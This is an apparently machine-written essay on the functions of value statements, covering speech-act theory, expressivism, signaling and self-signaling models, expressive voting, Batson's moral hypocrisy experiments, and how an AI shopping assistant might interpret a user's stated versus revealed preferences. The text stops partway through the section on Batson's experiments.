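# What statements of value are for: expression, aspiration and signaling, and how an AI should read them

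## What a statement of value can do besides describe

In a value statement, such as "I care about animals", someone says what they consider good, right or important, or what they want to be like. People make these statements to friends, pollsters and, increasingly, AI systems that will act on them. Philosophers, psychologists and economists all have theories that value statements have purposes besides describing the speaker. Those other purposes matter most when the speaker's conduct doesn't match the words.

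Suppose the woman who says "I care about animals" eats meat most days. She may be doing any of at least five things. She may be reporting a preference, meaning that she would rather animals didn't suffer and would give up something to prevent it. She may be expressing an attitude, as she would by wincing at slaughterhouse footage, without claiming anything about how her preferences rank. She may be signaling, which means giving an audience grounds to infer a trait they can't see directly, such as kindness. She may be reassuring herself that she is a decent person even though she eats meat. Or she may be setting herself a standard by describing the person she hopes to become.

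### Words that match the world, and words the world should match

The tools for telling these apart come mostly from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that many utterances that look like statements of fact have another purpose, wholly or in part. He distinguished what a sentence means from its force, which is how the speaker intends the listener to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat, so the words alone don't determine the force. Promising, warning, asserting and thanking are all speech acts. John Searle, Austin's student, wrote such acts as F(p), a force F applied to a content p.

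The words "I care about animals" also don't determine what the speaker is doing by saying them. The speaker could be describing their state of mind, making a pledge, or rebuking a guest who has just kicked the dog.

Forces differ in what philosophers call direction of fit, as an example that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe shows. A woman sends her husband to the shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical, but the contents of the cart should match the husband's list (world-to-word fit), while the detective's list should match the contents of the cart (word-to-world fit). If both lists say "butter" but the cart holds margarine, the detective corrects his list. The husband goes back to the shelf, because crossing out "butter" would not fix his mistake.

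Much of the dispute over value statements is about whether the speaker is describing herself, as a detective's list records what a shopper buys, or setting an aim, as the shopper's own list does. If "I care about animals" is a description, eating a burger is evidence that she got it wrong. If it is an aim, eating the burger is a failure to meet it, like buying margarine when the list says butter. Grammar doesn't settle which she means, since "I care" is in the present tense either way. Some speech acts, such as "thank you" and "Hooray for Arsenal!", seem to do neither. If her sentence is closer to "hooray for animals", the burger doesn't contradict it, although it may still make a listener wonder how strong the feeling is.

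Signaling belongs in a different category from all of these. A speaker can't persuade someone just by saying "I hereby persuade you", the way they can promise by saying "I promise". Austin called effects like persuasion perlocutions. Making a good impression is also a perlocution, an effect produced in addition to whatever speech act the speaker performs.

In Searle's account, a speech act is sincere when the speaker has the mental state it expresses, such as belief for an assertion, intention for a promise or regret for an apology. A sincere statement can still be a signal, because signaling depends on what the audience concludes. Someone who loves animals and says so in a job interview at a shelter is being honest and also trying to get the job. Insincerity doesn't make a statement empty, either. Austin held that a promise made with no intention of keeping it is still a promise, though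 a defective one. If our meat-eater pledges to cut down and doesn't mean it, her friends can still hold her to it until she takes it back.

### Voicing an attitude

Expressivism is a family of ethical theories that make expression the central purpose of moral language. A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), claimed that "you acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "you stole that money", and that "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. Charles Stevenson, in *Ethics and Language* (1944), added that the speaker also tries to recruit the listener, so "this is good" means roughly "I approve of it and you should too". Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) replaced the feeling with the acceptance of norms, which brings expressing a value much closer to setting a standard.

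Expressing an attitude differs from reporting one. "Ouch" expresses pain and can't be false, whereas "I am in pain" reports pain and can be false. Taken literally, "I care about animals" is a report, so Ayer's theory applies more directly to the related sentence "harming animals is wrong". In conversation, people use the two sentences almost interchangeably.

The standard objection to expressivism is due to Peter Geach. A person can say "if harming animals is wrong, then paying someone else to harm them is wrong" without disapproving of anything. Yet if she also accepts that harming animals is wrong, the conclusion about paying follows logically, and that seems to require "wrong" to mean the same thing throughout. It is hard to see how it could if the word's meaning is the disapproval a speaker expresses by using it, because she expresses none in the "if" clause. Expressivists have proposed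 several solutions, which philosophers still debate.

To read value statements, though, we need only the weaker claim that they usually express an attitude. An ordinary assertion expresses a belief, which is why "it's snowing, but I don't believe it is" sounds absurd, yet the assertion is still true or false. Likewise, a philosopher who thinks moral claims are straightforwardly true or false can accept that people who make them are usually voicing an attitude too.

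### What the speaker gets out of it

In 1960 the psychologist Daniel Katz asked why people hold and voice attitudes, and Simply Psychology's *Functional Attitudes Theory* summarises his answer as four functions. An attitude can organise the world so that it is easier to understand (the knowledge function). It can bring rewards or avoid penalties (the adaptive or utilitarian function), as when a newcomer to a group of vegetarians warms to their views. It can defend the ego, as when a person insecure about their intellect dismisses universities as elitist. And it can be value-expressive, meaning that people get satisfaction from voicing an attitude that fits their values and self-image.

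Ego-defensive attitudes are hard to change because challenging them directly raises the threat they protect against. If the meat-eater's sentence is mainly self-reassurance, pointing out that she eats meat may well make her repeat it more forcefully.

Herek (1986), who revived the functional approach after decades of neglect, divided Katz's list more simply, by whether the benefit comes from the object of the attitude or from expressing the attitude. For example, two women might both truthfully tell a survey that they care about animals, one because she loves her dog and the other because she enjoys being an animal person. The first benefits from the dog itself. The second benefits from saying she cares, and would do so however farm animals were treated.

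Katz was writing about attitudes, which concern particular objects, while values are more abstract and hold across situations. Milton Rokeach extended the functional idea to values in 1973. *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes* (Kristiansen and Zanna, 1994) describes his view that a value's function is closely tied to its content, so that wisdom lends itself to the knowledge function and social recognition to adjustment. If that held generally, a listener could infer the function from the words. But the link looks doubtful for caring about animals, which could serve any of Katz's four functions depending on the speaker.

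Her statement could also do several of these things at once. The woman at dinner may feel real pity, know the others are listening, feel a little better for having spoken and half intend to order the lentils next time. Someone who asks which of these she "really" meant assumes there is a single answer, and she may not know it herself.

### Why a machine can't stay out of this

A human listener can leave the meaning of a statement of value vague, but a machine acting on the speaker's behalf eventually has to interpret it to make decisions, such as which groceries to order.

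Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, from revealed preferences, which are what an observer infers from their choices. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats revealed preferences as one of six things an AI could align with. The others are instructions, expressed intentions, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, and values. Aligning with revealed preferences is attractive because behavioural data is available, the machine can respond in real time, and welfare economists have studied the approach at length.

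Gabriel's objections to relying on revealed preferences are also strong. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and some of their preferences are malicious. People who have had little learn to want little, so a machine that serves their choices will preserve their deprivation. Choices also give reliable information only about situations people actually face, so they reveal little about what people want in emergencies, which are rare. Gabriel's main doubt is whether a revealed preference has any authority, since the fact that she bought the mince doesn't show that anyone ought to help her buy more.

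A deeper problem is that behaviour doesn't determine what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in a simple formal setting in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p. The reward assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. The planner turns rewards into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, bias and weakness of will. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and reward fit the evidence if p(R) = π.

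Now put the meat-eater in a canteen with two dishes, where she always takes the meat. All four of these pairs fit:

| Reward for meat | Reward for lentils | Planner | What she is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the dish with the higher reward | She wants meat and gets it |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Takes the higher reward, except when hungry, when smell decides | She cares about animals and gives in |
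| 0 | 0 | Takes meat whatever the rewards are | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the dish with the lower reward | She hates eating meat and always does the opposite of what she wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. To prove this, they choose the planner that outputs the observed behaviour no matter what reward it receives. Watching a person for longer doesn't help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. The machine has no safe option either, because whatever it does, some reward function would leave it short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

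The last two rows of the table look silly, but preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying p to R gives back the behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The first, third and fourth rows add only a line or two of code to that description, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The second row needs more code because it has to specify when smell wins, for which foods, and by how much.

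Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic pairs are always more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. The result about opposites is firmer. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program barely grows. (Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language to make any chosen answer short.) So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who loves animals from one who loathes them but is so bad at acting on it that they behave the same way.

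Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less artificial example. Alice holds a strong poker hand, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have based her decision on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence to mean that he had the better cards. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

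But people make such judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these "normative assumptions" do not come from observation. A machine needs some too. One obvious candidate is the assumption that what people say about their own values is true. If the machine assumes this and asks Alice what she values, her answer will support the second row of the table.

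The blog post *Normative assumptions* explains that this solves less than it seems to, because people lie, mislead and misjudge themselves. One could train the machine to spot this using statements that people have labelled honest or dishonest, but those labels are human statements too. Someone who is misleading when she says "I am not racist" can be just as misleading when she adds that she was telling the truth. If other people do the labelling, the machine judges one group's words by another group's biases. According to the post, this procedure would be of some use as a definition of human values but would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

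The same post has a thought experiment about where bias ends and preference begins. In anchoring, hearing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for a product, and nearly everyone calls that a bias. The price they offer could also shift by the same amount because the seller insulted or complimented them, either privately or in a broadcast to the whole world. The author would call the response to the broadcast perfectly rational and place the response to the private insult somewhere in between. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the label depends on which influences the observer thinks ought to count. The meat-eater's dinners can be sorted in the same way. If she eats a roast because it smells good, many people would say she gave in. If she eats the same roast because her grandmother cooked it, most would say she was acting on something else she values.

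Suppose she has an assistant that does her weekly shopping, and it has heard her say "I care about animals" and seen three years of her receipts. It could treat the sentence as a target and start replacing the mince with lentils, or treat it as a flattering but mistaken self-description and keep buying the mince. The sentence could also be neither a target nor an error, because she was expressing a feeling or being good company at dinner and wasn't giving an instruction about groceries. When someone's conduct doesn't match a value statement, the assistant has to use the rest of the evidence to decide which reading is right.

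## Models of why people state values they may not act on

How much a listener can learn from "I care about animals" depends on why the speaker said it. She may want others to think well of her, want to think well of herself, or just enjoy taking the animals' side. Economists have modeled all three motives by treating speech as a choice with benefits and drawbacks, which lets them predict when people will talk about their values and when their words will match their actions.

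### Convincing other people

Suppose some people are committed to animal welfare and others are indifferent to it, and listeners can't tell them apart. Everyone gains a benefit b from being believed committed. To claim commitment, a committed speaker gives up c_L and an indifferent one gives up c_H, where L and H stand for low and high. These amounts are equal for a bare statement, but a speaker can add a sacrifice, for instance by promising her colleagues to bring only vegetarian food to work lunches for a year. Someone who already dislikes eating meat gives up less by making that promise.

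The committed speak if c_L ≤ b, and the indifferent keep quiet if b ≤ c_H. When both conditions hold, listeners can tell the two types apart by who makes the statement. Michael Spence used the same reasoning in 1973 to show that a degree could help employers pick out able workers even if students learned nothing useful while earning it.

Suppose 30% of people are committed, the benefit b is 10, and making the promise costs a committed person 4 and an indifferent person 12. A committed person gains 6 by making the promise and an indifferent person would lose 2, so only committed people make it. A listener who hears the promise can go from 30% confidence that the person is committed to certainty, and one who doesn't hear it can conclude that the person is indifferent.

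If both costs fall to 1, perhaps because people can show their support by clicking a button, everyone clicks, and listeners are back to 30% confidence that any given person is committed. Economists call this pooling. If the benefit is proportional to the listener's confidence, 30% confidence is worth 3, so everyone nets 2. The indifferent gain, since they used to get nothing, while the committed lose, since they used to net 6 and can no longer distinguish themselves.

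People click even though it convinces nobody, because listeners would assume that a person who didn't click was indifferent, and she would lose the 3. If listeners drew no conclusion from silence, everyone could spare themselves the click and still be 30% believed. So people can feel pressure to state a value even when their audience learns nothing from it.

A costly signal here is one that costs less for people who have the trait than for people who lack it. A high cost alone isn't enough, because if the promise cost everyone 9, committed people would have no more reason to make it than indifferent people.

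Cheap talk, meaning statements that are as easy to make when false as when true, can still be informative when a false statement wouldn't benefit the speaker. A guest can easily tell her host "I'm vegetarian" when she isn't, but if she would rather have the chicken, saying so means she won't get it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry information as long as the speaker's and listener's interests overlap enough. The host can therefore learn more from the guest's statement than the other guests can, since they will only admire her for it.

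In this model, when audiences prize a value more, more people profess it and each profession becomes weaker evidence of commitment. If the costs stay at 4 and 12 but b rises to 20, some of the indifferent also make the promise, and each one who does makes it less convincing. In a population of 100, they stop joining once 20 of the 70 indifferent people have promised. At that point 30 of the 50 people promising are committed, so listeners are 60% sure of each. Being 60% believed is worth 12, which equals an indifferent person's cost of promising. Once b reaches 40, everyone promises.

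All this assumes that listeners know the costs and the share of committed people, and that speakers differ in only one hidden way.

### Visibility and rewards

People usually have several motives at once, and an observer has to untangle them. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, model a person who chooses how much to do for a good cause. Call that amount a. People differ in v, how much they care about the cause, and in m, how much they care about money. A sponsor may pay a reward y for each unit of a. In slightly simplified notation, the person chooses a to maximize

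(v + m·y)·a − k·a²/2 + x·[α·E(v) − β·E(m)]

The term (v + m·y)·a is what the person gets directly from contributing, and k·a²/2 is the effort it takes. The bracket is their reputation. E(v) and E(m) are observers' best estimates of v and m after seeing what the person did and how much the act paid. The weights α and β measure how much the person wants to look caring and how much they want to avoid looking greedy. Visibility, x, multiplies the whole bracket and stands for things like how many people will hear about the act and how long they will remember it. Bénabou and Tirole had in mind deeds such as volunteering and giving blood, but a public pledge fits the formula just as well.

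When there is no reward, observers can infer how much a person cares (v) from what the person does. When there is a reward y, they see only the combined motivation v + m·y, where m is how much the person values money, so a generous contributor may want the money. If v and m are unrelated, normally distributed and equally variable across people, observers attribute only a fraction 1/(1 + y²) of any unusual effort to caring, which is a half at a reward of 1 and a fifth at a reward of 2.

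This can make rewards backfire. Suppose caring about the cause produces 4 hours of volunteering on average, each unit of reward adds an hour, and the wish to look caring adds 10 hours when nobody is paid. (Set k to 1 and β to 0 to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| Reward | Hours from caring | Hours from money | Hours from reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
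| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 14.1 |

A small reward cuts volunteering by almost half, and only a large one restores it to its original level. Rewarding statements of value similarly reduces what listeners learn from them. An interviewer at an animal shelter will discount even a sincere applicant's stated values, because anyone who wanted the job would say the same.

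Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to become blood donors. Without payment, 52% of the women and 28% of the men agreed. An offer of about $7 lowered the women's rate to 30%, while the men's rose slightly, to 37%. When people could give the money to a cancer charity instead, the rates were 53% for women and 33% for men. The model reproduces this pattern if women care more than men about being seen, or seeing themselves, as compassionate. Bénabou and Tirole assume this difference, and the figures they report don't measure it directly.

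Visibility also matters in voting and charitable giving. Patricia Funk studied what happened when Switzerland introduced postal voting, which made voting easier but also hid who had voted. Overall turnout did not rise, and it fell in small communes, where neighbors would presumably have noticed who came to the polls. Anonymous donations are typically under 1% of all donations, even though people tend to admire them most. Both facts are hard to explain if people vote and give only for the result.

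More publicity doesn't always encourage good deeds as much as one might expect, because some people care about their image more than others. When an act is very visible, observers start to suspect that the person did it to be seen. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, if people differ in how much they want to look caring but not in how much they mind looking greedy, the total incentive from reputation grows only with the cube root of visibility once visibility is high. Making good deeds eight times as visible would then only double that incentive.

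The model can also explain why everyone in one office professes a value that nobody mentions in another. Suppose v ranges from 0 to 1 with density 2v, so more people are near the top than the bottom and the average is 2/3. Speaking lowers a person's payoff by 5, but raises it by v through direct satisfaction and by 9 times the difference between speakers' average v and non-speakers' average v.

If everyone speaks, people assume that a lone holdout has v = 0. Speakers average 2/3, so the gap is 2/3 and speaking is worth 6 in reputation. That is more than the 5 a person loses by speaking, so even someone who doesn't care at all speaks. If nobody speaks, people assume that a lone speaker has v = 1. Those who stay quiet average 2/3, so the gap is only 1/3 and speaking is worth 3 in reputation. Even the most caring person gets only 4 in total, so she stays quiet. The same people, with the same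 values and the same loss from speaking, can therefore end up all speaking or all staying quiet.

This result depends on most people caring at least fairly strongly, so that their main worry is being mistaken for one of the few who don't. When only a few people care a great deal, speaking up is a way to stand out, and it becomes less effective as more people do it.

One limitation of the model is that everyone in it wants to look as caring as possible. Bénabou and Tirole contrast this with earlier work by Douglas Bernheim, in which people want their tastes to seem close to the mainstream. A speaker who wants this will moderate her statements among people who care less than she does, so predicting what she will say requires knowing what her audience admires.

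### Convincing oneself

Reputation can't easily explain why people profess values in a diary or an anonymous survey. Olof Johansson-Stenman and Peter Martinsson anonymously surveyed about 1,300 people on what mattered to them in a car. Bénabou and Tirole report that respondents put environmental performance near the top and social status near the bottom. Asked what their neighbors or average compatriots really cared about, they dramatically reversed the rankings. Car dealers' accounts of their customers fell in between. Perhaps the respondents were too cynical about their neighbors, but many also seem to have been too kind to themselves, even though anonymous answers couldn't improve their reputations.

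Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed that people learn about themselves from their own choices and care about what they learn. In their model, the value of a choice is its outcome utility, which comes from its consequences, plus its diagnostic utility, which comes from what it reveals about the person who made it.

Suppose the meat-eater is eating alone in a city where she knows nobody. Steak would give her 7 units of enjoyment and lentils 5. She would like to believe that she cares about animals, and being certain of it would be worth 5 units to her. If she orders the lentils, she will be 80% sure, and if she orders the steak, only 20%. The lentils are therefore worth 5 + (0.8 × 5) = 9 and the steak 7 + (0.2 × 5) = 8, so she orders the lentils even though no one is watching. If being certain were worth less than about 3.3 units, she would order the steak.

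*A Response to Prelec* discusses cases in which the two kinds of utility conflict. A former smoker would enjoy a single cigarette, and one does little harm, so its outcome utility is positive. But smoking it would be bad news about whether he has really quit. A Calvinist considering one pleasurable sin faces the same conflict. If God has already decided whom to save, the sin can't change the Calvinist's fate, but it might be a sign of it. Likewise, ordering lentils gives the woman in the restaurant evidence that she is kind without making her any kinder.

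The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people often can't observe their own motives directly, so they infer them from their behavior, much as an outsider would. Bénabou and Tirole need only the weaker assumption that people remember what they did better than why they did it. The woman may know tonight that she ordered the lentils because the steak was overpriced, but next year she will remember only that she was away on her own and didn't eat meat. The formula from the last section then applies to self-image as well, with her later self as the observer and x related to the chance that she forgets her motives.

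This explains private good deeds more easily than private talk. Telling herself "I care about animals" requires no sacrifice, so by the logic of the clicking example she shouldn't learn anything from it. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) argues more generally that people who reason correctly, and who know they tend to remember flattering evidence, can't on average end up thinking better of themselves than the evidence warrants. If 30 people in 100 are committed and all 100 tell themselves that they are, their average confidence should stay at 30%.

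One possible resolution is that people partly believe their own words. If each person gave half weight to their own words and half to the 30% figure, their average confidence would be 65%. Bénabou and Henkel cite several kinds of evidence that people fool themselves to some extent. For example, John Hamman and colleagues found that people who used fairly transparent excuses felt less responsible for selfish outcomes they had deliberately brought about.

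A person may keep stating a value even when she doesn't take her own words as evidence that she holds it. If she would take silence as a sign that she had stopped caring, stating it again lets her avoid that conclusion. The statement becomes something like a ritual, which she repeats without feeling any more convinced.

Explicit statements may also be harder to forget than omissions. Maja Adena and Steffen Huck tested an appeal for donations to help disadvantaged schoolchildren on people booking opera tickets online. Some customers could skip the donation only by ticking either "I have donated already" or "No, thank you". Others could carry on without ticking anything, and donations were significantly lower in that group. Bénabou and Henkel argue that reputation can't explain the difference, because the opera house saw who had donated in both cases. They think customers were uncomfortable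 lying or putting their refusal on record. But a compulsory box also makes people notice an appeal they might have scrolled past, which could explain part of the gap.

In a 2011 paper, Bénabou and Tirole extended the theory by treating moral identity as a stock that people invest in. The stock might include a record of good deeds, ties to a group or knowledge of a tradition. In Bénabou and Henkel's simplified version, a person starts with a stock A, and an action a raises it to A + r·a, where r is the amount each unit of action adds. The stock is worth more to people who are more confident that the identity is really theirs. For instance, a circle of vegetarian friends is worth more to someone who is confident she will stay vegetarian.

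Suppose the value of the stock is its size multiplied by the person's confidence, and that adding one unit means giving up 0.7. Someone who is 50% confident gains 0.5 from another unit and doesn't invest, while someone who is 90% confident gains 0.9 and does. Investing gives her a bigger stock and, when she looks back on it, more confidence. Bénabou and Henkel call the result escalating commitment, and their examples include workaholism, compulsive religious ritual and political activism. The process can leave people worse off overall, because each investment raises the value of the next one.

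On this view, private value talk can be a small investment. A woman who writes in her diary that she is the kind of person who cares about animals adds to the record she will later consult. Bénabou and Henkel note that confidence in one's own qualities can also motivate effort in people with limited willpower, so she may be more likely to get through a month without meat if she thinks of herself as someone who can.

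A person's identity can also put certain thoughts off limits. If merely working out how much money it would take to make her betray a friend is evidence of disloyalty, she has a reason not to work it out. When she says "I could never put a price on that", she may be accurately reporting what she refuses to think about, but listeners can't infer from it what she would do if someone offered her money.

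The theory has trouble predicting who will talk the most. People with a large stock and a settled identity have a lot to protect, which gives them a reason to talk. But Bénabou and Henkel observe that the most zealous people are often those with the least secure identities, such as adolescents, recent immigrants and new converts. Someone already certain of who she is learns nothing from one more declaration. Because these two effects work in opposite directions, self-signaling can explain why a past good deed leads to more good deeds or to fewer. The theory is therefore hard to prove wrong unless researchers first measure how sure people are of their identity.

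Self-image only partly explains what people do when nobody is watching. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler estimated that it accounted for about 19% to 34% of cases in which people declined free information about whether their choices would hurt someone else. Inattention and confusion accounted for some of the rest.

### Taking a side when one vote hardly matters

A voter gives up little by voting for a policy that would make her poorer. Gordon Tullock pointed this out in 1971, in an essay on why people who give little to charity may still vote for charitable policies. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed the idea into a general theory of voting in *Democracy and Decision* (1993).

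Suppose a policy would cost the voter C if it passed. Voting for it gives her an expressive benefit e, the satisfaction of having supported it, whatever the result. Her vote costs her C only if it changes the result, which happens with probability p. So she votes yes when

e > p·C

Suppose a ban on battery cages would add $1,000 to a voter's grocery bills over the years, and supporting it gives her satisfaction worth $2. If she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the result, a yes vote has an expected cost of one cent, so she votes yes and comes out $1.99 ahead.

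Suppose the same decision goes to a committee of five, including her, and the other four vote at random. Her vote decides the result if they split two against two. Four people can vote in 16 equally likely ways, 6 of which are ties, so p is 6/16, or 0.375. A yes vote now has an expected cost of $375, so she votes no, though her feelings about hens and money haven't changed. Her break-even point is a 1 in 500 chance of deciding the result.

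At the supermarket her choice always decides which eggs she gets, so p is 1. If buying cage-free eggs for years would also cost her $1,000 and give her $2 of satisfaction, she will keep buying the cheap ones, even though she may vote for the ban. In the model her preferences are consistent, though an observer might call her a hypocrite. She behaves differently because voting for the ban has a much lower expected cost to her than buying cage-free eggs.

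The probability p is harder to estimate than the example suggests. If 100,000 other voters each decided by tossing a coin, they would tie about once in 400 elections. A yes vote would then cost her about $2.50 on average, so she would vote no. If each of them instead had a 51% chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie would drop to roughly 1 in 190 billion. But she doesn't know exactly how the others lean. If there were a million of them and their support was equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%, her chance of being decisive would be about 1 in 100,000, the figure in the example. A yes vote therefore costs her much more on average when she expects a close race.

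But a yes vote in a large election doesn't prove expressive voting, because she may also want the ban for what it does for hens. Suppose she would pay up to B for that effect. She gets B only if the ban passes, so p multiplies it too, and she votes yes when e + p·B > p·C. If B is $1,500, she votes yes in both the election and the committee. An expressive voter's vote changes when p does, so identifying one requires seeing her, or people like her, vote at different levels of p.

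The theory also doesn't explain where e comes from. The ballot is secret, so she can't impress anyone with her vote unless she talks about it afterwards. If the satisfaction comes from seeing herself as kind, expressive voting becomes a form of self-signaling, with the same problem. A vote with an expected cost of one cent is weak evidence of kindness, and should be weak evidence even to the voter herself if she understands the arithmetic. Maybe she just enjoys voting this way, as a fan enjoys cheering for a team on television. But someone can get the same enjoyment from an unkind vote, such as one to punish a group she dislikes.

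### When audience, cost or decisiveness changes

The models disagree about what should happen when the speaker's circumstances change, and that gives researchers a way to test them.

| | Audience grows | Cost rises | Choice becomes more decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaling to others | More people profess the value, and listeners learn less from each statement | Fewer people profess it. Listeners learn more if the cost rises mainly for the indifferent | No direct effect, but a statement that brings real consequences is more credible |
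| Self-signaling | No direct effect, so value talk continues in private | Fewer people act on the value, and those who do have better evidence about themselves | Choices reveal more, so people have more reason to live up to the value or to avoid choosing |
| Expressive choice | No effect unless the audience adds to e | Support falls, but hardly at all when p is tiny | Support falls among people for whom the policy isn't worth its cost |

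None of the models establishes whether a person's real value is the one she expresses or the one she acts on when she has something to lose. The inequality e > p·C predicts the same two votes either way. People often trust a judgment less when the person making it has a personal stake, so the voter's having something to lose in the committee doesn't show that her vote there reflects her real value. A judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear its case, for example, because most people expect her to judge more fairly when she has no money at stake. By that standard, the election vote shows what the voter thinks is right, and the committee vote shows how much $1,000 can sway her from it.

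The signaling model separates the "committed" type from the "indifferent" type only by how hard they find it to send the signal, which doesn't show how much either cares. Turning down a cigarette is harder for someone who has just quit than for someone who never smoked, but the person who has just quit may care far more about not smoking. If the meat-eater finds a year of vegetarian lunches a sacrifice, the model classes her as indifferent, even if she badly wants to be someone who would find it easy.

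## Laboratory tests of moral hypocrisy and moral self-image

People who want to be fair and people who only want to look fair usually behave the same way. The difference shows when someone can look fair without being fair, and the psychologist Daniel Batson began setting up such situations in the laboratory in the 1990s. *Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) defines moral integrity as the goal of actually being moral, and moral hypocrisy as the goal of appearing moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. Someone can have the second goal even without an audience, because she may want to appear moral to herself.

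### Who gets the better task

*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes a procedure in which a participant believes that the experiment is about how rewards affect performance. The experimenter tells her about two tasks, an easy one that can earn her a raffle ticket for a $30 prize and a dull one that earns nothing. He asks her to decide which task she will do and which another participant will do, then leaves her alone behind a closed door. She will never meet the other participant, who won't know that anyone made a choice. Afterwards she rates her decision from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right).

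Batson and colleagues (1997), in *In a Very Different Voice*, tested 80 female undergraduates with versions of this procedure. In the first study nobody mentioned morality, and 16 of 20 women gave themselves the raffle task. Only one participant said afterwards that this was moral. Most of the women made the poor choice even though they could tell it from a good one. Sie reports that those who took the raffle task rated their decision 4.4 on average, and those who gave it away rated theirs 8.4.

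In the second study, the experimenter added that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance, and left a coin for the participant to flip if she wished. Ten of the 20 women flipped it. Nine of those ten ended up with the raffle task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip.

If the coins had decided, about five of the ten flippers would have got the raffle task, but nine did. A fair coin would give nine or more wins in ten flips only about 1% of the time (11 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes), so some of the women almost certainly lost and took the better task anyway. If five won honestly, then four of the five losers, or 80%, overrode the coin. That estimate is rough because there were so few flips, and its 95% margin of error runs from about one loser in ten to nearly all of them.

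In the third study, the experimenter proposed who should do which task, and the women were significantly more likely to accept the proposal when it gave them the better task.

In a later version, when participants knew that the other person would learn how they had divided the tasks, 80% used the coin, up from 50%, but participants still ended up with the raffle task just as often. The larger audience led more people to make a show of fairness without making the outcome fairer, as the signaling model in the previous section would predict. In another version, where poor performance could bring electric shocks, only 30% used the coin, and everyone took the better task.

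### Feeling fair after cheating

The nine women who flipped the coin and got the raffle task rated the morality of their decision 7.11 on average, while the nine who took the task without flipping averaged 3.56. Women who won the flip honestly could account for some of this gap, which looks like self-deception. If five of the nine flippers won and all rated themselves 9, the top score, the other four averaged 4.75, still well above 3.56. If six won and did the same, the other three averaged only 3.33, so the women who ignored the coin's result may have judged themselves as harshly as those who didn't flip.

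Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, checked this by secretly observing how the coin landed. Participants who lost the flip but took the better task anyway rated their decision 5.56, against 3.89 for those who took it without flipping. So flipping a coin and ignoring the result did leave people feeling somewhat fairer. But this gap is less than half the original one, so people who won the flip honestly probably explain a good part of the 1997 result. The paper also found no support for the idea that participants falsified the flip because they weren't thinking about social standards.

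*Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (Batson, Thompson and colleagues, 1999) tested two possible explanations for how someone manages to feel fair after this. A woman might misperceive what she did, for example by deciding only after the coin landed that heads meant the raffle task was hers. Or she might see accurately what she did but avoid comparing it with her standards.

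To rule out misperception, the experimenters labeled the two sides of the coin with the two outcomes. Participants who flipped it still got the better task far more often than a fair coin would produce. The experimenters then hung a mirror on the wall to make participants compare their behavior with their moral standards, because earlier research had found that people cheat less when they are self-conscious. The bias among coin-flippers disappeared, and even among those who didn't flip, the share taking the better task fell to 62%.

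A third study kept the mirror but left out the remark about fairness. Participants behaved worse and shifted their standards to match. When asked what the most moral way to divide the tasks would have been, four said taking the better task themselves, and another five said there was no morally right way. So self-awareness led participants to meet a standard if they already had it in mind, but otherwise gave them a reason to adopt one that their behavior already met.

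If that generalizes, the timing of a value statement matters. A woman who says "I care about animals" before dinner has committed herself to a standard, and a mirror or an awkward question can prompt her to live up to it. If the subject first comes up after she has eaten steak, she can define caring about animals in a way that allows eating it.

### Whether they meant to cheat

*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* (2014) presents evidence that hypocrites know what they are doing and are managing other people's impressions, whereas Batson thinks they deceive themselves. Its three studies had 256 participants in total and used the dictator game, in which one person divides money between herself and someone who has no say. In the first, people said one thing and did another. In the second, they behaved differently depending on whether their choice affected the payoffs.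 In the third, they were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result.

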